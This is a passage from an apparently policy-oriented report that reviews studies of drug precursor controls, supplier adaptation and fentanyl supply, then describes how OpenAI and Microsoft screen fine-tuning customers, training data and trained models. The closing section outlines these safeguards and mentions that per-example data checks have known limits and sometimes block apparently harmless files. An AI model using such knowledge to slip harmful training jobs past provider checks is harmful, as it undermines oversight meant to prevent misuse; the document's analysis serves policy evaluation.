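The table shows four of the most successful interventions, with the results that Giommoni and colleagues collected from the original papers. "Points" are percentage points.

| Intervention | Drug | Price and purity | Other changes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, 1989 | Heroin | Price +93%, purity −40% | Seizures −27% | 2 to 5 years |
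| | Cocaine | Price +36%, purity −4% | Seizures −28% | 1 to 2 years |
| | Methamphetamine | Purity −17 points | In California, hospital admissions −35%, arrests −44% | Up to 3 years |
| Closure of a US supplier, 1995 | Methamphetamine, in California | Price +$70, purity −70 points | Hospital admissions −50%, treatment admissions −35%, arrests −50% | 4 months for price, about 18 months for the rest |
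| US sodium permanganate rule, 2006 | Cocaine | Price +100%, purity −35% | Seizures −22%, past-year users −32% | Little or no recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| Closure of a Mexican supplier, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Not measured | Treatment admissions −56% in Mexico and −48% in Texas, past-year US users −35% | About a year for admissions, at least 7 years for use |

Seizures are the hardest of these figures to interpret, because they fall both when there are fewer drugs to find and when police search less. They are better evidence when price and purity data support the same conclusion, as they did for heroin after 1989. That year's law required wholesalers to keep records and firms to give at least 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. It also let the authorities suspend shipments and disqualify customers.

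In a 2009 study, the economists Dobkin and Nicosia examined the 1995 closure of a company that had been diverting chemicals to methamphetamine makers. How long the effect seemed to last depended on the measure. The price was back to normal after four months, when hospital admissions were still far lower than before the closure. Purity, arrests, and admissions to hospitals and treatment centres took about 18 months to return to near their earlier levels.

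The closure also came in the same year as the August 1995 law, and Cunningham's team found very similar falls in California after that law: 48 per cent in hospital admissions, 51 per cent in arrests and 39 per cent in treatment admissions. The review counts the law and the closure as two successes, but two teams probably measured the same fall separately. The agreement between their results makes it more likely that the fall was real. It is much less clear how much of the fall was due to the law and how much to the closure.

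The 2006 rule controlled sodium permanganate, which had come into use as a direct substitute for potassium permanganate. The 1989 law had restricted potassium permanganate because cocaine makers used it. US production and exports of sodium permanganate, still unrestricted, surged in the early 2000s. After the government began to control it in December 2006, the price of cocaine in the United States doubled. A separate study by Delcher and colleagues found that cocaine-related hospital stays among mothers and newborn babies also fell. If the rule did cause these changes, it worked by restricting the substitute that the 1989 law had left available.

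In late 2005 Mexico introduced a general limit on imports of pseudoephedrine, after which treatment admissions fell by 12 per cent in Mexico and 11 per cent in Texas. The effects were far larger in March 2007, when the Mexican authorities moved against Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company they suspected of importing the chemical without authorisation, and seized more than $200 million in cash. A complete ban in 2008 had no measurable effect in the United States, though the earlier measures may have left little for it to remove. The larger effect of the action against Unimed suggests that much of the illicit supply had passed through that one firm, in which case closing it would matter more than a stricter rule for everyone else.

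### How long the effects lasted

Giommoni and colleagues conclude that methamphetamine controls typically worked for between four months and two years. The heroin market took two to five years to recover from the 1989 law, and the cocaine market had not recovered seven years after the 2006 rule. They attribute the difference to methamphetamine producers' greater adaptability. These producers can change their method or chemicals and can move fairly easily, whereas heroin and cocaine producers are more closely tied to particular places and have fewer chemical substitutes.

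The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 1989 law restricted ingredients for all three drugs at once, so it is the fairest comparison available. Cocaine recovered in one to two years, while methamphetamine use in California stayed lower for up to three years. Some methamphetamine effects outlasted the two-year limit by a wide margin. After the 2007 closure in Mexico, the number of US users partly recovered in 2013 but was still below its old level when the data ended in 2014. The case that cocaine controls last longer therefore depends almost entirely on the result for the 2006 rule, which is one of the results critics find hardest to believe.

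A market can also recover in some respects but not others. Nationally, methamphetamine purity began to rise again three years after the 1989 law and passed 80 per cent of its former level within five years. But the numbers of Californians who injected, swallowed or snorted the drug were still lower nine years after the 1995 law. Perhaps some people who stop using a drug during a shortage don't start again when the shortage ends. Producers recovered through imports, new chemicals and new methods.

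### Whether users changed drugs

If people had replaced methamphetamine with heroin or cocaine, arrests and hospital admissions for those drugs should have risen as methamphetamine became scarce. Giommoni and colleagues found no evidence of this in any of the studies. In the data they collected, alcohol-related hospital admissions rose slightly and marijuana arrests increased after the 1995 closure, but these minor exceptions don't amount to a general switch. Hospital and police records would not include anyone who changed drugs without falling ill or being arrested, so the finding is stronger evidence against a large shift than against a small one.

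Users did switch between forms of methamphetamine. After Mexico limited pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, US samples of the most potent form fell by about 40 per cent and weaker forms became more common. Treatment admissions fell in Texas and Mexico, but surveys detected no drop in the number of US users. Giommoni suggests that people may have kept using methamphetamine but suffered less harm from each dose.

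### Doubts about the heroin and cocaine results

Almost all the evidence on heroin and cocaine comes from Cunningham's team; the only exception in the review is the study of mothers and newborns. In 2015 Jonathan Caulkins, who studies the drug trade at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to the team's cocaine findings in a commentary whose title asked whether chemical controls were a "miracle from a black box". According to Giommoni, Caulkins said the work was either the "most significant drug policy paper of this century" or wrong. Caulkins wanted other researchers to repeat the analysis, test it on other countries' data and look for different kinds of evidence.

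Giommoni's own critique, nine years later, raises four problems:

- **The effects appear too soon.** Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to travel from the coca field to an American street, but Cunningham's team dates the change in US prices and purity to the moment a rule took effect. The team's answer is that producers kept no stocks of the chemical. That could explain a quick fall in production in Colombia, but cocaine already on its way to New York should still have arrived.
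- **Colombia changed its policy at about the same time.** A new defence minister took office in July 2006 and moved resources from destroying coca crops to disrupting production and trafficking. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent and closures of laboratories by 26 per cent. This alone might have reduced US supply.
- **The start date of Mexico's controls varies.** Two of the team's studies use November 2005, when imports began to fall. A third also treats January 2005, when Mexico decided to act, as an intervention, and that date happens to match a sudden change in the data. Giommoni found no sign of deliberate manipulation.
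- **The Canadian results are hard to reconcile.** Two Canadian rules in 2003 preceded rises of 16 and 14 points in the purity of US methamphetamine. A third, in January 2004, preceded a fall of 14 points.

Giommoni and colleagues don't conclude that the studies are wrong. The results on US methamphetamine in the 1990s are the best supported, because Dobkin and Nicosia reached similar ones independently. Methamphetamine also has a shorter route from producer to user than cocaine, so a rapid effect is easier to believe. For cocaine, Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test, which is to check prices and purity outside the United States. Every country that imports cocaine gets it from South America, so prices and purity should have changed in those countries too if the 2006 rule deprived producers of an essential chemical.

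### The argument over fentanyl

None of the 26 studies covers fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most of the recent rise in US overdose deaths. Those deaths have since fallen by 40.5 per cent, from 112,418 in the 12 months to the peak of August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of precursors helped to cause the drop.

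In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter, Caulkins and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that fentanyl had become harder to obtain, most likely because of restrictions on precursors, and that deaths had fallen as a result (summarised in the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) describes the evidence. The purity of the fentanyl that US authorities seized dropped at around the time deaths did, and the amount seized fell too. Deaths also began to fall at about the same time in Canada, which has very different drug policies but whose producers buy from the same Chinese suppliers.

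Users noticed a shortage as well. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, a conference abstract, found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1 per cent) on a Reddit forum about fentanyl between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (about 3.6 per cent) between July 2023 and October 2024. Reddit posters are not typical of all fentanyl users, and a word can spread through a forum by imitation, but an increase this large is hard to dismiss.

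The common alternative explanation for the fall of roughly half in fentanyl deaths is better treatment and wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, judge that changes in the supply of naloxone and the addiction treatment buprenorphine were too small to explain a fall that large.

Evidence of a shortage doesn't show that precursor controls caused it. The cause most often suggested is a Chinese crackdown. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Chinese embassy said that the government shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025. But the US and Chinese presidents announced their agreement on the subject in November 2023, months after deaths had begun to fall. Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the *Science* paper, thinks China may have started earlier without saying so.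 Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this because Beijing would have wanted credit.

Mexico's timing fits better. In May 2023 it widened its legal definition of precursors, raised penalties and set up a system to track imports. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, found a significant decline in recorded shipments of precursors to Mexico from June 2023. These records leave out smuggled and mislabelled chemicals, so some of the decline may reflect a shift to smuggling or mislabelling. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's 2025 assessment gives some support for a real shortage. It cited signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to obtain key precursors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

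The most detailed challenge, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, September 2026), repeated the *Science* paper's comparison of purity and deaths for each of four US regions. If purity drove deaths, the two should have risen and fallen together. The table gives the change in national fentanyl purity and in each region's monthly rate of fentanyl deaths.

| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
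|---|---|---|
| National fentanyl purity | +102% | −55% |
| Deaths, Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Deaths, Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| Deaths, South | −15% | −47% |
| Deaths, West | +9% | −44% |

Deaths fell in every region but the West while purity doubled. Dasgupta and colleagues also compared deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment, neither of which could plausibly cause overdose deaths. The correlations were 0.63 and −0.73, both stronger than the 0.37 that the *Science* paper reported for purity. Many things rose and fell in the years after the pandemic, so a correlation of that size is weak evidence of a cause.

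This weakens the purity evidence considerably, but the idea of a shortage less. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the purity figures are unreliable because in 2023 and 2024 the US authorities concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer. If so, part of the apparent doubling may never have happened on the street, and the fact that deaths did not follow it is weak evidence of how strong street fentanyl was. The analysis also covers two periods of only 15 and 12 months and has no regional figures for purity.

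Timing is a bigger problem for any explanation that begins in mid-2023. Dasgupta counts eight states where the overdose death rate peaked in 2020, 17 in 2021 and another 20 before mid-2023. Something else must have started the decline in most of the country. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* points to a shrinking number of people who use opioids, and cites a model from 2022 that predicted a peak in opioid deaths in 2023, before either government's crackdown. Even so, deaths in all four regions fell fastest in 2024, so a shortage could have accelerated a decline that was already under way.

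One estimate of how much of the decline in deaths was due to supply is small. Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, compared US states month by month. They associated a fall in fentanyl's share of drug seizures, from 28.8 to 23.2 per cent, with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2 per cent of the total decline. Their measure reflects how many seizures contained fentanyl, but not how much there was or how strong it was. If dealers responded to a shortage by diluting what they had, the measure would barely change, so supply may account for much more than 9.2 per cent of the decline.

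The newest data suggest a rebound in one region. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used urine tests from patients in addiction treatment, which avoid the problems of police samples. In the West, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. They then rose by 268 per cent over the next two years, to about one and a half times their early 2023 level. Over the whole period, concentrations fell by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South.

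The western rebound came as powder, which is usually stronger, replaced counterfeit pills, and several western states had more overdose deaths from late 2024. One would expect this if suppliers there had found new sources or a new product. Reuter and his colleagues had already suggested, according to Fortune (2026), that producers in Mexico and Canada might have found other suppliers, which would explain why the national decline in deaths had slowed. But a precursor shortage that began in China or Mexico should have eased everywhere at about the same time, and two years after the rebound began in the West, the other three regions had not seen one. Local changes in what dealers sell probably explain part of the pattern. The data are much better evidence that people's exposure to fentanyl fell than for any particular estimate of how much precursor controls contributed.

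## How drug suppliers adapted to precursor controls

Most of the precursor controls that researchers have evaluated did not work, and Giommoni and colleagues trace the failures to three causes. Some rules covered chemicals that drug makers were not using. Others reached only small producers, who supplied a minor part of the market. Still others closed off an important source, but drugs or chemicals arrived from elsewhere. These shifts in supply also help explain why many successful controls lost their effect within a few years. Restrictions on fine-tuning could fail in similar ways.

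### Controls on chemicals that producers did not use

Heroin makers use an industrial chemical called acetic anhydride. Heroin became much scarcer after the 1989 US law restricted this chemical. In 2005 the US government extended the controls to commercial mixtures containing more than 20 per cent acetic anhydride, but this time the price, purity and seizures of heroin did not change. Producers typically relied on the pure chemical rather than the mixtures covered by the new rule.

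James Cunningham's team, which studied the rule, suggested that it might still have helped by preventing producers from turning to mixtures if the pure chemical became scarce. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe the heroin that producers would have made without the rule. The history of cocaine controls gives the idea some support, since exports of an unrestricted substitute surged some years after the 1989 law. A rule of this kind will look like a failure in any study that measures only what happened to the market afterwards.

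A 1996 US law took effect in two phases. Hospital admissions, arrests, price and purity did not improve after the first phase, possibly because large methamphetamine producers made little use of the products it covered. After the second phase added restrictions in 1997, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California fell by 53 per cent, but they began to rise again a year later.

Drug producers also took advantage of exemptions. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how methamphetamine producers moved from one unregulated source to the next. The 1989 law covered bulk powder but not processed products. Later laws tightened the rules on tablets but exempted those sold in blister packs, in 1996 and again in 2000. By the early 2000s, many US producers were buying ordinary cold remedies, so states began to regulate pharmacies.

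### Controls that reached only small producers

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted shop sales of cold remedies containing pseudoephedrine or ephedrine, in much the same way as the federal act of 2006, and 24 of them required a logbook of buyers. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had a law with those that did not. Their basic model is

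$$Y_{st} = \beta\, OTC_{st} + \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{st}$$

Here *Y* is a measurement in state *s* and month *t*, such as the number of laboratories police discovered. *OTC* is 0 before the state's law and 1 after it, and β is the effect of the law. α accounts for lasting differences between states, γ for anything that affected every state in the same month, and ε for chance. Other versions also account for each state's own trend, the weather and unemployment.

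| Measure | Estimated change after a state law |
|---|---|
| Laboratories discovered | −36% |
| Smallest laboratories | −32% |
| Medium laboratories | −54% |
| Largest laboratories | −22%, possibly due to chance |
| Production capacity in the state | −26% |
| Price per gram (average $49) | Between −$1.83 and +$2.89, not distinguishable from zero |
| Purity | Up by 7 to 10% of its earlier level, on weak evidence |
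| Positive drug tests at work and in hospitals | No detected change |
| Arrests for possession or sale | No detected change |

The fall of 36 per cent is about five fewer laboratories per state each month, from an average of about 14. The true fall may have been larger, because police in some places used the logbooks to find repeat buyers and so may have discovered a larger share of the laboratories. Suppose police discover 20 of 100 laboratories. If a law halves the number of laboratories to 50 but police now discover 22 per cent of them, they will count 11, a fall of 45 per cent when the true fall is 50 per cent.

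*Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014), the published version, gives the same figure of 36 per cent. The authors infer that people could get methamphetamine made outside their own state.

The domestic industry's limited share of the market also helps explain why users noticed so little. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that small and medium domestic laboratories supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004, while 53 per cent probably came from Mexico. If the laws removed about a quarter of domestic capacity, they removed roughly a tenth of the national supply. Foreign producers, who already had more than half the market, could probably replace that easily.

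The finding on consumption is less certain than the finding on laboratories. The workplace testing data end in April 2006, so they include less than a year of follow-up for the states that acted late. A urine test also detects methamphetamine for several days after use, so someone who took half as much would usually still test positive. The laws may therefore have led some people to use less without stopping, a change the tests would usually miss.

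Two states went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. After Mississippi's 2010 law, seizures of laboratories there fell by a further 50 to 77 per cent, depending on the study. The economists Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi with a combination of states that had followed a similar path before the law. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and they expected little change in use because production might move out of state. (James Cunningham, who led the earlier time-series studies, is a different researcher.) Oregon's 2006 prescription law had no measurable effect even on laboratories, probably because an earlier restriction on shop sales had already left few to close.

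Some small producers found ways around the sales limits. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported that laboratory incidents fell after the state and federal restrictions but rose again once producers changed how they acquired pseudoephedrine. Elsewhere, imports replaced local production. WAMC's *Mexican 'Ice' Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* (2007) describes Aurora, a Missouri town of 8,000 people, where police had been finding about one laboratory a month but by 2007 found about one a year. But the police chief said the town now had "ice", the crystal form of the drug, most of which came from large laboratories in Mexico.

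A restriction that leaves drug use unchanged can still reduce the local harm from production. Small laboratories expose the people who live in or near them to toxic chemicals and fire, and Dobkin and colleagues count the decline in laboratories as a success in itself. Mother Jones' *Crystal Math* (2013) reports that the annual cost of cleaning up laboratories in Oregon fell from $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011, and that the number of children endangered by drugs in Mississippi fell by 81 per cent after the prescription law. Laboratories were already declining across the country before most states acted, so not all of this improvement can be credited to the laws.

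### Supply from elsewhere

Freylejer and Orr (2023) give the most detailed estimate of how far imports weakened a precursor control in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*. They studied the same US laws of 2004 to 2006 and found that the number of laboratory seizures fell most in the middle of the country. One likely reason is that imports already dominated the market near the Mexican border and were harder to obtain far from it. The regions in between had local laboratories and were close enough to Mexico for imports to replace them.

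Freylejer and Orr then built an economic model of production from data on seizures and prices. They estimated that the laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. They also calculated prices for a scenario in which buyers could not switch to Mexican methamphetamine, and concluded that switching cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase. The table shows the regional estimates that Giommoni and colleagues took from the paper.

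| | Closest to the Mexican border | Farthest from the border |
|---|---|---|
| Import share before the laws | About 60% | About 40% |
| Import share after the laws | 75 to 85% | 60 to 75% |
| Rise in price | 30 to 35% | 40 to 55% |

Suppose a quantity of methamphetamine sells for $100 and precursor controls raise production costs by 150 per cent. Without imports, the price would reach $250 if it rose in proportion to costs. If imports cancel 70 per cent of that $150 increase, the price rises to only $145, so the controls lose most of their effect but buyers still pay more than before.

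Giommoni and colleagues estimate that the price rose by 30 to 55 per cent. They call this increase "minimal" in their discussion, but it is small only in comparison with what would have happened without imports. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Dobkin and colleagues that the price undercover buyers paid rose by at most about 6 per cent. They found no fall in purity either, so dealers were not raising the price indirectly by diluting the drug.

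The studies may disagree partly because their methods can detect different effects. Dobkin and colleagues compared states with and without a law in the same month. If the laws made methamphetamine more expensive throughout the country, this comparison would miss the increase. Dealers trade across state lines, so some of the effect may have spread to states without a law. Freylejer and Orr modeled how the laws changed costs and prices, which let them estimate what would have happened without imports. But their results depend on whether the model describes the market correctly, and nobody can check the estimates for a market without imports against real prices.

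The other possible explanation is that drugs sell for much more than they cost to make. The Spinoff's March 2026 article *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ* notes that production can account for only a fraction of the street price because of large mark-ups. If that fraction were a fifth, and dealers did not raise their mark-ups, a 114 to 190 per cent increase in production costs would add 23 to 38 per cent to the street price. Imports would offset most of that, leaving an increase of 4 to 14 per cent. Dobkin and colleagues could easily have missed an effect near the bottom of that range. New Zealand is a remote market with unusually high prices, so the fraction may differ in the United States.

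The two studies agree that domestic production fell and imports replaced much of it, but they don't settle how much effect the restrictions still had after that. Evidence from actual purchases suggests the effect on price was small, though a moderate national increase is possible. d'Este's working paper on the same restrictions also treats them as a shock that raised the price.

Results were worse in Canada, where new federal controls took effect in three phases in 2003 and 2004. Hospital admissions for methamphetamine rose by 20 per cent after the second phase and 21 per cent after the third, while admissions for cocaine, opioids and alcohol did not change. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) cites the original Canadian study's explanation that production moved from small operators to criminal organisations better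 able to get round the rules. Giommoni and colleagues think that Mexican producers filled the gap in the US market. Both may be true, but there is little direct evidence for either, and the Canadian data stop in 2005.

The Czech Republic had 264 of the roughly 300 illicit methamphetamine laboratories reported in the European Union in 2017. When the government began gradually tightening the rules on cold remedies in 2009, most producers were running small "kitchen" laboratories on remedies from local pharmacies. *The relationship between the regulation of licit medications containing pseudoephedrine* (Petruzelka, 2020) found that legal sales fell but smugglers brought the medicines in from neighbouring countries with weaker rules. Large laboratories appeared, Vietnamese organised crime groups became more involved, and some production moved abroad. When the neighbouring countries tightened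 their own rules, imports from outside Europe increased.

Petruželka and Barták tested part of this account with monthly figures from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules changed gradually, they searched the data for dates when the average shifted instead of choosing a date in advance. Neither methamphetamine arrests nor hospital cases of intoxication fell overall. Arrests of foreign nationals rose to a higher level in June 2009 and arrests of Vietnamese nationals did so in March 2010, soon after the tightening began.

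These dates seem to fit the theory well, but the June 2009 date is uncertain because the arrest records for 2009 were missing and the researchers estimated them statistically. Arrests also depend on whom the police decide to investigate, and a new police focus on drugs in 2013 probably explains why arrests rose that year. The study is good evidence that the Czech rules did not shrink the market, but only suggestive evidence that they moved it to organised crime.

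Australian researchers found hints of a similar shift. In 2005, Queensland introduced an electronic system for tracking pseudoephedrine sales, with inconsistent results. The researchers attributed its limited effect on production partly to new ways of making methamphetamine and to imports from elsewhere, including high-quality crystal methamphetamine from Asia.

### How Mexican producers replaced a banned ingredient

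Methamphetamine production in Mexico fell in 2007 and 2008 as the country tightened its restrictions on pseudoephedrine and ephedrine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Producers then got around the controls by using other precursors, and both production and the flow of methamphetamine into the United States rose sharply.

The substitute was worse at first. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls* associates it with the weaker forms of methamphetamine that spread in the United States after 2005. But the Salt Lake Tribune's *Mexican meth trade supplants at-home labs* (2014) reported DEA figures showing that the purity of Mexican methamphetamine rose from 39 per cent in 2007 to nearly 100 per cent in 2014, while the price of a pure gram fell from $290 to about $100. According to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, most of the methamphetamine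 available in the United States by 2010 was made from the new precursors. The number of methamphetamine samples that US authorities seized rose by 75 per cent between 2014 and 2019.

The DEA figures begin in 2007, when Mexico's restrictions were already causing a shortage, so the fall in price looks somewhat larger than it would if measured from a more normal year. Even so, Midgette and Reuter (2024) write that methamphetamine is now cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s, before most of these controls existed.

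The ban may have caused the improvement, since it gave producers a strong reason to learn to use another ingredient, and once they had learned, they could make more of the drug than before. But they might have found the same method without a ban, because a cheaper method is profitable in any case. The shortage was valuable while it lasted because some people did not use the drug in those years. A full assessment has to weigh that benefit against the possibility that the controls also hastened the arrival of a cheaper and stronger product.

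Midgette and Reuter also suggest that cheap methamphetamine may have drawn Americans away from cocaine. They think demand must explain the decline in cocaine use, because Andean production grew substantially over the same decade. Cheap methamphetamine may also explain the low cocaine use that James Cunningham's team attributed to the US sodium permanganate rule of 2006. Methamphetamine prices fell from 2007 onwards, during much of the period the team studied, so the rule may have had a smaller or shorter effect on cocaine than it appears from the team's figures.

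### Designer precursors and the limits of a list

A list of controlled chemicals works only if drug makers depend on the chemicals listed. They can now order "pre-precursors", from which they make the precursor themselves, or designer precursors made to get round the list. Banning a designer precursor affects almost nobody except drug makers, whereas banning a cold remedy affects many legitimate users. But suppliers can replace a designer precursor with another chemical before the regulator has finished listing it.

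*Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes how fentanyl suppliers began shipping precursors that the rules did not cover after China controlled fentanyl and its chemical relatives. Governments then banned the two main precursors internationally, and suppliers began producing alternatives.

Regulators have tried to act faster. Under Canada's Bill C-12, as it stood in November 2025, the health minister could temporarily control a new precursor before completing the full regulatory process. The Canadian Drug Policy Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, objected that decades of evidence show such controls do not reduce the supply of drugs and instead push producers to adapt. The large effects of the 1989 US law and the Mexican closure contradict the claim that controls never reduce supply. But all the successful controls in the review date from 2010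 or earlier, before designer precursors made lists much easier to avoid, so they don't prove that listing precursors faster would work now.

NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) found from trade records that the volume of shipments had been broadly stable since 2020, but the routes, intermediary countries, companies and types of chemical had all changed. A decline on one route or in one chemical may therefore mean that the trade has reorganised rather than shrunk.

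*Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, published in 2026 by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports a similar pattern for methamphetamine worldwide. Between 2014 and 2024, seizures of the drug rose threefold, while seizures of its precursors fell by 85 per cent and the number of laboratories that authorities dismantled fell by 94 per cent. UNODC attributes the contrast partly to larger laboratories and a move to countries with weaker controls. Changes in reporting also account for some of it, because some countries no longer count storage and dumping sites as laboratories.

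UNODC also reports that producers relied increasingly on alternatives to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine between 2014 and 2021. As some of those alternatives came under international control, producers in several countries appear to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of the precursors seized in 2024. Controlling a substitute does not help much if producers can again get the original chemical from another source.

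*The Mekong methamphetamine economy*, a report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, cautions that seizures are a poor measure of how much methamphetamine exists. They are an even poorer guide to precursors, because customs officers are unlikely to seize a chemical that is not on their list. Seizures of listed chemicals could therefore fall steeply while methamphetamine production grew. The Global Initiative also found that producers in the Mekong region of South-East Asia had switched to a wide range of substitute chemicals. That finding fits UNODC's account of adaptation and does not rely on seizure totals.

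### The lasting cost to buyers of cold medicine

In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the controls were probably worthwhile at first. The benefits shrank as producers adjusted, but people with colds could not adapt in the same way and went on facing purchase limits, identity checks and less effective substitutes. Blemings and Cunningham think these continuing burdens may have cancelled out the early gains.

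A hypothetical law illustrates their reasoning. It prevents $10 million of harm a year for two years and nothing afterwards, and it costs legitimate buyers $2 million a year. After two years, its net benefit is $16 million. After ten years, its total costs equal its total benefits, and every further year produces a net loss. An evaluation that stops when the effect on drug makers wears off will miss most of the cost.

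Prescription rules can burden legitimate customers heavily. Mother Jones reports that pseudoephedrine sales in Mississippi fell by 99.5 per cent after the 2010 law required a prescription. Most of the people who stopped buying it had done nothing wrong, unless almost every earlier buyer was making methamphetamine. Some will have found another remedy that worked well enough, so the fall in sales overstates the harm to these customers.

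If some benefits also last, the balance is better than the example of the $2 million law implies. Fewer home laboratories mean fewer fires and poisoned houses each year, even when imported methamphetamine keeps the drug market at its former size. GAO's finding that laboratory incidents rose again weakens this argument for laws that only limited purchases. Prescription laws may have a more lasting effect, but they also place a greater burden on buyers. That burden also depends on whether a law targets large or small producers, because a wholesale control can disrupt a major supplier without placing any requirements on pharmacy customers.

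### When the substitute is more dangerous

Giommoni and colleagues found no general move from methamphetamine to other drugs after precursor controls. The best-known case of a restriction that may have pushed people towards something worse is the 2010 change to OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was harder to misuse. Misuse of OxyContin fell, and deaths from heroin began to rise soon afterwards.

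In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula tested whether the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin pushed people to heroin. If so, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common before 2010, since every state received the new pill at the same time. They did. The economists attribute a substantial share of the national rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the reformulation.

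*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) disputes this, using new definitions of the market and its substitutes. It argues that earlier research overlooked generic oxycodone, which contains the same opioid and remained available in forms that were easier to misuse. On this account, many people switched to generic pills, and the reformulation did not increase heroin deaths overall. The two studies disagree about which substitute people chose, and so about whether the new pill was merely ineffective or did serious harm.

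A restriction can cause more harm than it prevents even if most users quit. Suppose that 100 people misuse a drug and a restriction makes it unavailable. If 70 of them stop and the other 30 switch to a drug that is four times as dangerous, the harm is equivalent to 120 people using the original drug, an increase of 20 per cent.

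## How providers gate fine-tuning, and how well the gates hold

Fine-tuning restrictions can prevent misuse, or move it elsewhere, only if they stop harmful jobs. A provider can check the customer, the training data and the trained model, then monitor how people use the model and close the accounts of those who misuse it. OpenAI and Microsoft describe most of these checks publicly but give no figures on how well they work. The best evidence is from researchers whose more thorough check caught a little over half of a set of difficult harmful jobs.

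### Who may submit a job

OpenAI set a low first barrier to fine-tuning. In August 2024, it opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on any paid plan, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Training cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and for the first five weeks every organisation got a million free tokens a day. With a payment record, the provider can trace and close an account, but it learns little about what the customer intends to do.

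Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry cloud service, sets a higher barrier for GPT-5. In May it made reinforcement fine-tuning of the model generally available, but only to customers it approves (Microsoft, 2026). In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a way of scoring answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An approval process can catch applicants who have no plausible business or who can't back up a false identity when questioned. It is much less likely to catch a dishonest employee of an approved company or a thief using that company's account. Honest applicants have to wait for a decision, and students, independent researchers and new firms probably find it hardest to prove that they are trustworthy.

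### Checks on the training data

OpenAI's software screens the training examples and the customer's test examples when a job starts, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Large files take longer to screen, but a customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check as it worked in 2025. Software looked for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job failed if any of these exceeded a fixed severity. Microsoft then told the customer which categories had caused the failure and did not charge for the job.

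Screening training data takes little compute because it happens before training begins, and it should stop someone who uploads a file of violent threats. But in 2025, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute found basic limits to any check that judges training examples one at a time. A provider therefore also has to test the fine-tuned model.

Data checks also block customers who appear to have done nothing wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model, although the same file had worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The customer had run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, and it had flagged nothing. Another customer complained that people could spend time and money perfecting a dataset and then find it blocked a month later. Nobody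 outside OpenAI can check whether these files were harmless, and the customers could not find out what was wrong with them.

### Tests of the trained model

After training, OpenAI tests the new model before the customer can use it. The test covers 13 categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence, sensitive data, propaganda and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the same test for models trained on example answers. Microsoft simulates conversations with the trained model and withholds it if harmful answers exceed a set rate, using the same four categories it uses for training data.

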